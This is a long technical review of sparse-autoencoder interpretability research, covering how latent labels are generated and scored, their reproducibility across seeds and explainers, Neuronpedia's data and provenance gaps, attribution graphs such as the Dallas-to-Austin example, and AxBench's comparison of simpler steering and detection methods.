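In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights, which can't have learned any concepts, and scored the labels in the usual way. If scores measure what a model has learned, they should be low for these models.

The team used models from the Pythia family with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Some had their initial weights from before training. In others, the team replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread, either keeping or replacing the original vector for each token. As a control, the team fed a trained model a fresh random vector at every token, so two occurrences of the same word, such as "Thursday", got unrelated vectors. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 latents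 from each SAE and did the fuzzing.

In the largest model, the trained and random versions had similar fuzzing scores at every layer tested. The control scored close to chance, so the test was working.

Labels for a model with random weights can be correct. The word "Thursday" always enters the model as the same vector, and the random layers scramble that vector in much the same way each time. An SAE can therefore find a latent that fires on "Thursday", and an explainer can label it correctly, but the label is not evidence that the model has learned anything about days of the week.

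A second measurement, of whether each latent's strongest examples concentrated on one token or spread over many, did distinguish the trained models from the random ones. In trained models, latents spread over more tokens in later layers, as expected if those layers deal with more abstract things, while latents in random models mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

Bricken and colleagues, however, had found that automatic scores did distinguish trained from random one-layer models, and Heap and colleagues also saw a wider gap in their smallest models. Earlier work on chess found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because rare words already correspond to particular meanings before a model processes them, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two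 pieces at once, need not be rare. They also accept that some latents in trained models clearly reflect learned computation, and they recommend routinely comparing trained models with random ones.

This result is easy to confuse with EleutherAI's earlier finding that an SAE with random weights, applied to a trained model, scored only 0.55 on fuzzing, against 0.76 for a trained SAE. Fuzzing can therefore detect a useless SAE, though it is much worse at detecting a useless model.

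### Scores that change when someone repeats them

A score that changes when it is measured again is of little use for choosing a latent. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored about 250 latents from each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, while changing one part of the procedure at a time. It measures reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents. A value of 1 means the latents keep their scores, and values near 0 or below mean the differences are noise. The first number in each table cell is for Pythia.

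| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Source of the text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Random choice of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Explainer model | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Choosing different examples from the same text completely changed how latents ranked by simulation score. For simulation and detection, the ten best latents on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance. Some change in rankings is expected when the source of text changes, since a latent for computer code should score badly on Wikipedia, but the rankings also did not agree between two general collections of web text.

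Averages concealed the changes in individual latents' scores, because a mean or median can hold steady while some scores rise and others fall. Mean detection scores on Pythia stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across four sources of text, and EleutherAI had also found that switching datasets barely changed the median score.

The sample was only 10,000 passages of 32 tokens each, which may account for some of the noise. A latent as rare as number 15291 in Llama Scope would fire on about 38 of those tokens. Larger samples should help, but sample size doesn't explain why fuzzing scores changed so much when only the wording of the label did. That finding also weakens the case for fuzzing as the best substitute for human judgement, although it did well in EleutherAI's ratings. Van der Ben and colleagues found detection the most stable scorer overall and advise against relying on fuzzing alone.

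### One label for several meanings

All these tests assume that a single label should cover everything a neuron or latent does. *NeuronScope* (2026) instead allows several labels for each neuron in Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o proposes explanations of the examples that activate a neuron most strongly and splits those explanations into separate meanings. Software groups similar explanations and keeps the most central one from each group. GPT-4o then revises each label up to five times, writing eight candidates per round, and a simulator picks the candidate that best predicts the neuron's activations. The resulting labels predict activations better than labels written in one pass.

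This answers a common complaint from players of Neuronpedia's game, but some of the gain may come from extra attempts, because the method chooses among up to 40 candidates by the same kind of score that it reports. The method also starts from strong activations, so it would still leave unlabelled any meaning that produces only weak ones. The experiments covered only the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers.

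### Two experiments on Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia's usual explainer prompt worked poorly for a latent whose role is to promote the next word, because it showed only the text on which the latent fired. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) introduced a prompt that also lists the output tokens the latent promotes and the tokens that immediately follow its strongest activations. If those following tokens share a pattern, the explainer writes "say" and then the pattern.

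Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much more capable model than the usual explainers, had labelled one latent "citation numbers". The new prompt produced the label "say 8", because the token after every top activation was an 8. The promoted tokens didn't help with this latent, since they were unrelated to the number. For another latent, the promoted tokens were decisive in changing the label from a mixture of locations, political words and code to "cities".

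Lin made these the default labels for ten layers of Gemma 2 2B in Neuronpedia's attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how latents influence one another. The evidence for them consisted of examples, without scores. Lin warned that the new prompt might miss subtle patterns in longer passages because it asks for very short labels and relies on lists of tokens, although he hadn't yet found a case. A label such as "say 8" also sounds like a claim about what the latent causes, but the explainer inferred it from which token came next in existing text. To confirm it, someone would have to alter the latent and check whether the model produced more 8s.

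The second experiment, in May 2026, used no example texts. It used natural language autoencoders, which are pairs of models that Anthropic had released. In each pair, a verbalizer describes an activation vector in English, and a reconstructor predicts the vector from that description. In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Lin and Chanin report giving the verbalizer the direction of an SAE latent instead of a full set of activations. It wrote passable labels for some latents.

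The verbalizer costs less to run than a leading model, and nobody has to choose a prompt or a set of examples. But Lin and Chanin called the work "super unscientific" and said they had "no idea why this (sometimes) works".

They also tried three ways of using the two models to score labels from ordinary explainers:

- "nla_reconstructor" turns the label into a vector and compares it with the latent's direction. It failed, giving almost every label a very bad score.
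- "nla_verbalizer" has the verbalizer describe the latent, then measures how similar that description is to the label. It worked acceptably.
- "nla_verbalizer_last" does the same with only the description's last paragraph, and worked slightly better.

Lin and Chanin suspect that the first method needs a step to bring the latent's direction closer to the model's normal activations. The reconstructor learned to produce whole activation vectors, each the sum of many latents, so a single latent's direction may be an unfair target. The third method works only because these particular verbalizers write three paragraphs and describe the token itself in the last.

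The two methods that worked measure whether two descriptions agree, without testing the label against the latent's activations. Both descriptions can be wrong. Lin and Chanin warn that the verbalizer sometimes confabulates incorrect explanations. According to *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), training may not remove such errors, because a description can contain a false claim and still allow the reconstructor to recover the vector. Agreement with a verbalizer is best treated as supporting evidence for a label, not proof that it is right.

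### What a high score supports

Suppose a latent fires in one passage in 500, and its label scores 0.94 on detection because the scorer accepts 90% of the passages that activate the latent and 2% of those that don't. In 10,000 ordinary passages, the scorer accepts 18 of the 20 that activate the latent and about 200 that don't. A new passage that fits the label therefore has only about an 8% chance of activating the latent, despite the label's high score.

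A reader can conclude from the score of 0.94 that the label picks out activating passages much better than chance on text like the test sample, which is enough to make the page worth opening. But the reader can't tell from the score whether the label is too broad unless the test included near misses, such as passages about running backs for a tight-end latent. Someone comparing two latents would also need to check that the gap between their scores persists on a fresh sample.

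A high intervention score is better evidence than any detection score that a latent affects the model's output. It supports the claim that changing the latent by about the tested amount tends to push the model's text in the direction the label describes. The model may still produce the same kind of text without using that latent, so showing that it normally uses the latent also requires testing whether removing it changes the behaviour on prompts where the behaviour occurs.

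## Opening the database and reproducing a label, 2025 to 2026

Running such tests on someone else's atlas requires its data and preferably its code. Lin released both for Neuronpedia on 31 March 2025, after the project had paused most other changes for two months. The data exceeded 4 terabytes and covered 11 models, with over 60 million latents and other concepts, over 50 million labels and over 3 billion activations. By August 2026 Neuronpedia advertised more than 5 terabytes. Neuronpedia's undated guide *API and Exports* describes more limited access, with full downloads for some SAEs and the rest available by email, usually within 48 hours.

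The download contains three billion activations for 60 million entries, or about 50 per entry, so it holds only a sample of each latent's activations. The sample is still large enough for checks that nobody could do by browsing. A researcher can score a random sample of labels with one method, count how many came from a weak explainer, or relabel a whole layer and see how many labels change. Testing a label on new text still requires running the model and the SAE.

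The release also lets people run their own copy of the site. According to an April 2026 copy of the instructions on Ecosyste.ms, the database starts empty and the user imports one SAE at a time, which can take up to an hour. The software doesn't check that an import is complete, so a page may be missing only because a download failed. A separate server runs the model for steering or trying new text.

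The same instructions give the command that generates a set of feature pages. The command uses 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, the same as on the page for latent 15291, and takes between 30 minutes and a few hours. A sceptic can therefore rebuild a page from the weights and compare it with the public one. The command also sets the precision of the model's arithmetic, which feature pages don't list separately.

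### What it takes to regenerate a label

A label is the end of a long chain of choices. To produce one again, a researcher needs:

- the exact version of the model
- the SAE's weights
- the place in the model where the SAE reads activations
- the text sample
- the number and length of the prompts
- the examples shown to the explainer
- the explainer's prompt
- the explainer model and its version
- any random choices, such as seeds and sampling settings
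- the date

Three feature pages on Neuronpedia show how much of this a visitor can find. They cover latent 26 in Bloom's SAE for layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, latent 130263 at layer 11 of the chatbot version of Llama-3.1-8B, and latent 119906 in the larger Llama Scope SAE for layer 17.

| | GPT-2 Small | Llama chatbot | Llama Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | named | named | named |
| SAE weights | file path | file path | name of the set only |
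| Place in the model | exact | exact | layer and "residual stream" |
| Text sample | OpenWebText | "Various" | SlimPajama |
| Prompts | 24,576 of 128 tokens | not shown | 24,576 of 128 tokens |
| Examples shown | not shown | not shown | "top20" in one method's name |
| Explainer prompt | method name | method names | method names |
| Explainer models | gpt-3.5-turbo, gpt-4o-mini | gemini-2.0-flash, o4-mini | gpt-4o-mini, claude-3-7-sonnet-20250219 |
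| Random choices | not shown | not shown | not shown |
| Date | not shown | not shown | not shown |

The Llama Scope page reads "No Configuration Found", but the layer and size are enough to find the SAE in the release by He and colleagues. The entry "Various" is a more serious gap, because nobody can recover the top examples without knowing which text they came from.

To find the explainer's prompt, a visitor has to follow the method name to another page. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* and *np_acts-logits-general* each link to a fixed version of the code. The first links to specific lines and lists the explainer's input as 24 tokens around each strongest activation and the top ten promoted tokens. The page for the older "oai_token-act-pair" method, which produced labels on all three feature pages, refers only to the default prompts in the code's "main branch", which can change. A reader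 who knew a label's date could look up the prompt in the code's history, but the feature pages show no dates.

The explainer model is even harder to identify exactly. A name such as "claude-3-7-sonnet-20250219" identifies one version, but "gpt-4o-mini" doesn't. Both are closed models, and once a company withdraws one, nobody can regenerate its labels, only write new ones with a different model.

Labels can be bad even when the records are good. The general explainer specifies a label of 3 to 20 words. For one latent in Google's Gemma 3 27B, gemini-2.5-flash-lite produced hundreds of words of reasoning, including several abandoned answers, and broke off partway through. Neuronpedia stored all of it as the label, a mistake that a length limit would have caught.

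Van der Ben and colleagues propose a shorter checklist for papers that score labels. Papers would report the text's name, size and subject matter, the number of examples and how the researchers chose them, the explainer's name and version, the number of random draws, and at least one measure of stability. The last two items would help an atlas most. On Pythia-160M, the random draw of examples alone accounted for 59% of the variation in simulation scores, while the design of the SAE accounted for less than 7%, so two SAEs can easily appear to differ in quality because of the examples drawn.

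The same study found that labels stayed similar in meaning, by automatic measures, even when their scores changed a lot. A regenerated label will therefore often resemble the original, but its score is much less likely to match.

### "Lens", "con" and "science/tech"

The Llama chatbot latent in the table has two labels. The one from Gemini-2.0-flash is "lens". The one from OpenAI's o4-mini, which was given a different prompt, describes the latent as firing on "technical camera-equipment terms", most strongly on "lens", and on related words such as "aperture" and "focal". The latent's top promoted tokens are "lens", "Lens" and "lenses", which fit both labels.

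These labels describe the same core behaviour but differ on what else activates the latent, which is easy to test. A sentence about a camera's aperture that never mentions a lens should activate the latent only if o4-mini's label is right. A sentence about contact lenses should activate it if the label "lens" is right, but probably not if the latent is specific to cameras.

A latent at the first layer of Gemma 2 2B has labels that conflict more seriously. Gemini-2.0-flash labelled it "con" and OpenAI's gpt-4.1-nano labelled it "science/tech". The example displayed on Neuronpedia is about a study population that was "non-consecutively included", so the first label seems to describe part of a word and the second the topic of the passage. Both explainers used the same prompt, so the difference probably comes from the choice of model or chance. "Con" is more plausible because the model has done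 little processing of the passage's context by the first layer. In another case, two explainers independently gave a Llama Scope latent the same label, "consciousness".

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) turns such comparisons into a method. Social scientists often have several people code the same interview and treat agreement as a sign of reliability. DECODE applies this idea to three explainers and three scoring methods, and displays the results for a person to judge. The person first looks for pairs of latents that divide a concept arbitrarily, then decides whether the labels fit, and finally decides whether a failure came from the SAE or the explainers. Software extends these judgements from a small set to the rest. Three experts tried the system on 16,384 latents.

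Kim and colleagues acknowledge that explainers may share biases. Explainers given the same top examples can also agree on a label that fails on all other examples. Their agreement is therefore only weak evidence that a label is correct, though disagreement is still a good reason to distrust it.

The prompt and the text sample can matter as much as the explainer. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes pages for an OpenAI model trained only on Python code. The usual prompts produced labels like "snippets of code", while a prompt written for Python produced "for loop and its iterable". Ordinary Python files also contained comments and names the model had never learned, which made the top examples unreadable, so Neuronpedia had to simplify the files first.

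### When a cited label changes

In November 2025 Neuronpedia rewrote many of its Gemma Scope labels. Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* lists 26 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, which together have about 1.6 million latents, or roughly 5% of Gemma Scope. Neuronpedia produced the new labels with a general prompt designed for reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash. It also added pages for three layers of the 27B model.

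It is unclear from the announcement whether the new labels replaced the old ones or were added alongside them. The site can keep both, since its page for the GPT-2 latent still shows "mentions of blog posts", from gpt-3.5-turbo, above a newer label from gpt-4o-mini. Neuronpedia's exports include labels, but a current export contains an old label only if it is still in the database. For the refreshed layers, the dependable source for the old labels is a copy downloaded before November 2025. Labels written by people may also disappear, because contributors can ask Neuronpedia to delete their data.

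Suppose a paper from early 2025 reports steering a model with a Gemma Scope latent labelled "deception", and its link now leads to a page labelled "courtroom testimony". The steering result is unaffected, because the model, SAE and index still identify the same direction. The new label may suggest a better reading of the result. But if the paper chose its latents by searching for labels that mention deception, a reader who repeats the search may get a different set.

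A paper's labels are easier to trace later if it prints the indices of the latents it used, the wording of their labels, the explainer and the date. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how AI agents use tools, does some of this. It identifies each latent by model, SAE and index, and treats Neuronpedia's labels as a cross-check rather than as the truth.

### A different seed gives different latents

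All of this assumes that everyone uses the same SAE weights. Someone who retrains the SAE may not find the latent at all, because training starts from random numbers that depend on a setting called the seed. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested how much the seed matters.

They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of the neurons in the sixth layer of Pythia-160M. Both SAEs saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the seed differed. Since index numbers don't correspond between SAEs, a standard procedure, the Hungarian algorithm, found the one-to-one pairing *π* with the highest total similarity:

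Σ cos(*dᵢ*, *d′*_*π*(*i*))

Here *dᵢ* is the direction of latent *i* in the first SAE, and *d′*_*π*(*i*) is the direction of its partner in the second. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Paulo and Belrose paired the latents twice, once using the decoder's directions and once using the encoder's. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both.

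The SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. With nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight SAEs. SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Larger SAEs overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap.

An unshared latent can still have a good label. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 on detection. The nearest latent in the SAE trained with the other seed responded to fragments inside longer words, so an atlas built from that SAE would have no page closely matching the first latent's.

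A shared seed can also create misleading similarities. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. If researchers find matching latents in neighbouring layers, some of the matches may come from that shared seed.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. In *Position*, they argue that researchers should prioritize consistency between runs, partly because labels could then carry over from one SAE to the next. When they paired the latents of two SAEs trained on language-model activations, the average cosine similarity was about 0.80. They used TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest latents for each token. Llama Scope also used TopK during training.

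The 0.80 is an average cosine similarity, not a share of latents, so it conflicts with Paulo and Belrose's numbers less than it appears to. If 60% of pairs had a cosine of 0.97 and the rest 0.55, the average would be about 0.80, but 40% of the latents would fail the 0.7 test. Song and colleagues also found that pairs of SAEs with higher averages had more similar labels.

The two groups disagree more sharply about which SAEs are stable. On artificial data with 16 true features, Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs recovered the features almost perfectly, scoring 0.97 compared with 0.63 for standard SAEs. Their theory explains why this can happen when an SAE has the right size and reconstructs its input exactly, but nobody knows the right size for a real model. On real models, Paulo and Belrose found TopK SAEs less stable than standard ones.

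*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found the same on a larger scale. The researchers trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, differing only in their starting weights, and recorded how often each latent reappeared with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They also compared several types of SAE. In the table, "Standard" means an SAE that penalises total activation, and a JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent.

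| SAE type | Latents active per token | Variation reconstructed | Latents in at least 95% of runs | Latents in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |

The most stable SAE here is also the least accurate at reconstruction. Longer training made the TopK SAEs more stable, but about 8% of their latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

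Removing the unstable latents harmed the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable latents fired less often, and mostly on surface details such as punctuation and fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their labels, compared with 11% of the labels for stable latents. GPT-5 could distinguish the two kinds with 88% accuracy using only the labels, so an atlas's maintainers might be able to flag doubtful pages without training a second SAE.

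The directions of unstable latents differed between runs but fell in much the same region of activation space, so these latents are not simply noise. Similarly, two people can describe a flat sheet of paper using axes drawn at different angles, and both be correct. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with 100 artificial features, 20 of them confined to a plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly every time, while latents for the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. An atlas entry for such a latent therefore describes a direction that would have been different in another run.

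Retraining SAEs to see which latents reappear also distinguished a trained model from a random one, which label scores had not done. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, hardly any of the latents reappeared from run to run, although labels could still get high detection scores, as Heap and colleagues would have predicted.

The latents an SAE learns also depend on the amount of training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of latents closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference's level long before 50 million tokens, and label scores sometimes fell as the data increased, so a user could not have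 told from either measure that most of the latents were different.

Ghosh and colleagues recommend checking reproducibility when a study depends on individual latents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) advises researchers to report stability across seeds and to describe an SAE's latents as one of several valid approximate decompositions. An atlas's maintainers could report stability by training a second SAE for each set and showing each latent's closest match. That would roughly double the compute needed for training, which is trivial for GPT-2 Small but prohibitive for most groups at the scale of Gemma Scope.

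### Wrong numbers and repeated experiments

The provenance list could include an eleventh item, the software that ran the model. OpenAI's slightly wrong activation function for GPT-2 had changed the numbers behind Neuronpedia's first pages, and nobody noticed for months. On 31 August 2026, Lin (2026) announced in *Introducing* the program that now runs Neuronpedia's models, interp-engine. In a more systematic check, his team compared interp-engine's outputs for more than 50 models with those of other interpretability programs and of Transformers, a widely used library for running open-weight models. The team found several incorrect outputs in other programs and helped to fix them.

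Lin doesn't name the programs or give the size of the errors, so a reader can't tell whether they affected published results. Agreement between programs is also imperfect evidence, since they can share a mistake. But the validation scripts are public, so anyone can rerun them. Interp-engine also gives standard names to 34 places inside a model, which should reduce confusion over terms such as "layer 6", which means different things in Bloom's set and Llama Scope.

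In an April 2026 update, Lin, Chanin and Hanna introduced MechInterp-Replication, a community project for replicating whole experiments. Its creator, Zach Goldfine, was learning interpretability research through the ARENA course. A user asks an AI coding agent to repeat a named paper's experiments on a chosen model, then submits the results to a shared collection. Small models can run on a laptop.

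Goldfine's first attempt was a draft replication of an Anthropic paper on emotion concepts, using six open-weight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Lin and colleagues hoped the project would add larger models, code that others could quickly rerun, and comparisons with replications done by hand. The comparisons matter most because, without them, a failed replication might mean either that the original finding doesn't extend to small models or that the agent made a mistake.

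### Which atlases will last

Goodfire deprecated its hosted interface for exploring a Llama model, but anyone can still study the SAEs it released. According to Goodfire's list of posts, it released SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B in January 2025. Ten months later, Neuronpedia put the 70B model's SAE online with labels and search by activation, and soon added steering. Notes from the old interface are useful only if they record which SAE it ran on.

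It is unclear whether OpenAI's Microscope and Nanda's Neuroscope still fully work. If a paper cites a neuron from either site, though, anyone with the model's weights can use the neuron's layer and index to find it without the site.

Neuronpedia is better protected than any of them. Its code has a licence that allows free reuse, and by April 2026 people had copied it 98 times on GitHub, according to Ecosyste.ms. If the site closed, a copy with imported data could still show its feature pages, and a local server could run the smaller models. Label search would be more likely to fail, because even a private copy sends each query to an OpenAI model that turns text into numbers, and the search returns nothing without it. If OpenAI withdrew that model, someone would have to process every label again with a replacement.

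## How atlases change which hypotheses get tested

By October 2026, visitors to Neuronpedia could search 50 million latents and other directions by label or by running their own text through a model. Label search makes it easy to start testing a hypothesis about deception, for example, but it covers only what an explainer has named. Researchers with a hypothesis about a pattern that has no common name have to start from examples.

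Even a named concept can be hard to find. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "interest", which could mean a bank rate, a hobby or attention. The user also has to choose an SAE, often by trial and error. Gemma 2 2B, for example, has separate SAEs for each of its 26 layers. The ConceptViz tool suggests better queries, shows which layers' labels match them best, and lets the user test a latent on new text or steer the model with it. Its search still relies on the labels that GPT-4o-mini wrote for Neuronpedia, some of which are wrong.

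Looking at latents without a query can turn up things nobody would have searched for. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described building classifiers from a few SAE latents to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. From the latents, they saw that their two datasets also differed in formatting, for instance in whether a prompt ended with a bracket. A classifier could have used that difference to tell the datasets apart without learning anything about harm. The team cleaned the data, but thought they could plausibly have found the problem without SAEs, given more time.

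### Which models are cheap to study

Some researchers say they chose models based on which SAEs and labels already existed. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods for detecting concepts in a model and steering it towards them. They preferred models that already had SAEs, to reduce training, and used the chatbot versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They left out the 27B model because the SAEs Google had released for it had no public list of labels. Neuronpedia added pages for that model ten months later.

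Labels also influenced which SAEs AxBench used. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) points out that AxBench used the Gemma Scope SAEs that Neuronpedia had already labelled, in which relatively many latents fire at once. Earlier work had suggested that sparser SAEs steer better, but the paper found that sparsity made little difference, so the convenient choice seems to have done little harm.

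Neuronpedia also chooses models based on what researchers ask for. In November 2025 it added Llama 3.3 70B, its largest model so far, by popular demand and "just in time for your ICLR rebuttals", the replies authors write to reviewers at a major machine-learning conference. An author whose reviewer wants results on a bigger model has an obvious reason to pick the one already online.

The home page listed 40 models in October 2026, including 18 from Google's Gemma family and 12 from Alibaba's Qwen. If researchers mostly use listed models, they could mistake a quirk of those two families for a general fact about language models. But hosting also makes it easy to test a result from one model on another. Researchers can also use unlisted models, as the company Goodfire did in a November 2026 study of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Neurons are part of the model, so the team didn't need to wait for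 anyone to train an SAE.

### From Dallas to Austin

Gemma 2 2B completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might first identify the state as Texas, or it might associate Dallas directly with Austin. Both routes give the same answer, and a page about a single latent can't show which one the model used.

In June 2025, Neuronpedia introduced Circuit Tracer with Anthropic and two members of its fellows programme, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski. The tool draws attribution graphs, which show how latents influence one another and the model's answer on a single prompt.

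The latents in these graphs come from transcoders. A transcoder takes the input to a layer's neurons and predicts their output as a sum of a few learned directions. Each latent therefore has one direction that it reads from the input and another that it writes to the output. An SAE also uses a sum of a few learned directions, but it reconstructs the activations at one place in the model, so it doesn't describe how the neurons turn their input into their output.

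The program runs the prompt and records which latents are active on each token. It also records how far each transcoder's prediction falls short of the real output, and adds these shortfalls to the graph as "error nodes" so that the parts add up to what the model computed. Next, it fixes two things at their values for this prompt: how much each attention head draws on each earlier token, and the rescaling the model applies before each step. With these fixed, the path from one latent to a later one is linear, and the influence of a source *s* on a target *t* is

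*w*ₛₜ = *a*ₛ (*d*ₛᵀ *J* *e*ₜ)

Here *a*ₛ is the source's activation, *d*ₛ is the direction it writes, *e*ₜ is the direction the target reads, and *J* is a matrix that represents the computation between them. If a Dallas latent has an activation of 4, and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the input of a Texas latent, the edge between them has a weight of 2. The program then removes nodes and edges that have little influence on the answer.

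The remaining graph is usually still too large to read, so users group similar nodes into named "supernodes". Hovering over a node shows its label and top examples. In the Dallas graph, a group of Texas latents lies between the word "Dallas" and the latents that promote "Austin", which supports the two-step account. A researcher can test this by replacing the activations of the Texas latents with those of California latents. If the group represents the state, the answer should change to "Sacramento".

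A graph took a few seconds to make, and Lin reported in mid-June that users had already made almost 5,000. At first the site could trace only Gemma 2 2B on demand, but researchers could upload graphs they had made of other models.

### What a graph leaves out

In November 2025 Neuronpedia began showing two scores for each graph that measure how much the error nodes matter. Influence on the answer can be traced back either to the words of the prompt or to error nodes, where the tracing has to stop. The replacement score is the share that reaches the words. The completeness score is the share of each node's direct input that comes from latents or words, averaged over all nodes, with more weight given to those with more influence on the answer.

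The replacement score is usually lower than the completeness score because errors compound at each step. Suppose every node gets 83% of its input from latents or words and 17% from errors. The completeness score is then 0.83. But if the path from the words to the answer has three steps, only 0.83³, or 57%, of the influence on the answer traces back to the words.

The subgraphs in Giuseppe Birardi's *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) had similar scores to these, about 0.54 for replacement and 0.83 for completeness. So nearly half the influence on the answer came from something the explanation didn't cover, even though each step looked mostly complete.

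Birardi wanted to group nodes by fixed rules instead of by hand. His program gets a graph from Neuronpedia, and a language model writes "probe prompts" with the same sentence structure as the original prompt. The program records how each latent responds across these prompts and uses the rules to group the latents. A latent that fires on the state's name in every prompt would belong in a different group from one that fires just before "Austin". On prompts about US capitals, the groups were easier to interpret than those from a method that clusters latents by geometry. Latents in early layers tended to work across prompts, while later ones specialised in promoting particular words.

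Neither score tests whether the groups have the right names, since both would stay the same if someone renamed the Texas group "cowboys". Birardi tested the groups by swapping latents between prompts and comparing the effect with that of random swaps. The random sets had the same number of latents in each layer and came from outside the groups that matched the concept. Without that comparison, a changed answer might show only that disturbing enough latents disrupts the model.

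Both scores also ignore attention. The program holds the attention heads fixed, so even a graph with perfect scores can show that information about Texas reached the last word of the prompt but not why the model moved it there. In April 2026 Lin and colleagues added a version from the OpenMOSS group at Fudan University, which works on Qwen3-1.7B. It includes nodes for attention and shows which pairs of latents made the model attend from one position to another.

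The choice of transcoder is another source of doubt. Neuronpedia lets users redraw a Gemma 2 2B graph with a different set of transcoders, in which each latent can write to many later layers instead of one. If the Texas step appeared with only one of the two sets, it would be weak evidence about the model.

### A thousand graphs nobody asked for

Studies keep returning to the Dallas prompt and similar questions about capitals. OpenMOSS used the Dallas prompt to demonstrate attention nodes. Birardi worked on state capitals, as did the neuron study described earlier in which "Austin" flipped to "Texas". *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) also used capitals to test whether a language model could group the latents in a graph when given all their labels. The model produced a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts.

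Capitals make a good first test because everyone knows what the intermediate step should be, but success on them is little evidence that the method works on prompts where nobody knows the steps in advance. A language model that reads "Dallas", "Texas" and "Austin" in a list of labels can guess that Texas is the intermediate step with little help from the graph. Patel and colleagues also found that the groups were as interpretable as those made by people, but they relied on automated metrics. Their method takes the labels as given, so an error in a label carries over into the group.

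Their last experiment is more promising for discovery. They used the program to annotate 1,000 graphs of the model completing text from Wikipedia, then used a language model judge to flag the ones that deserved a person's attention. Nobody had to start with a hypothesis about any of the prompts. The judge's choices will still limit what people see, but less than a search for a known concept would.

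Public graphs in a common format can also attract questions from other fields. Michael Kenney, whose background is in the physical sciences, wrote a tool that searches these graphs for recurring patterns of connection without needing any labels. He borrowed the method from systems biology.

### Simple methods against the hosted latents

An atlas of latents can lead researchers to assume that finding a concept in a model means finding its latent. AxBench tested whether simpler methods find concepts better. The team used 500 Neuronpedia labels as concepts for each of four SAEs, two for Gemma 2 2B and two for Gemma 2 9B. GPT-4o-mini wrote texts that expressed each concept, and the Gemma model's ordinary answers served as negative examples. The training set for each concept had 144 texts, half of each kind.

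The simplest competing method was difference-in-means, which averages the model's activations on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it. Researchers can use the resulting direction in the same way as a latent's, but finding it requires a few dozen examples of each kind instead of an SAE.

In the detection test, each method scored new texts for how strongly they expressed the concept. Some texts were near misses, such as one that used a related word in another sense. The measure is the chance that a text with the concept scores above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

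In the steering test, the model followed ordinary instructions while each method pushed it towards the concept. A language model rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (*c*), following the instruction (*i*) and being fluent (*f*). The overall score was

3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*)

An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but a zero on any rating makes the score zero. This prevents a method from winning by making the model produce incoherent text about the Golden Gate Bridge. For each concept, the team used five instructions to choose the best strength and another five to test it.

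| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the team's own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent that best fits the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Asking the model to mention the concept worked more than five times as well as the labelled latent. Difference-in-means also beat the latents, though its steering score was poor.

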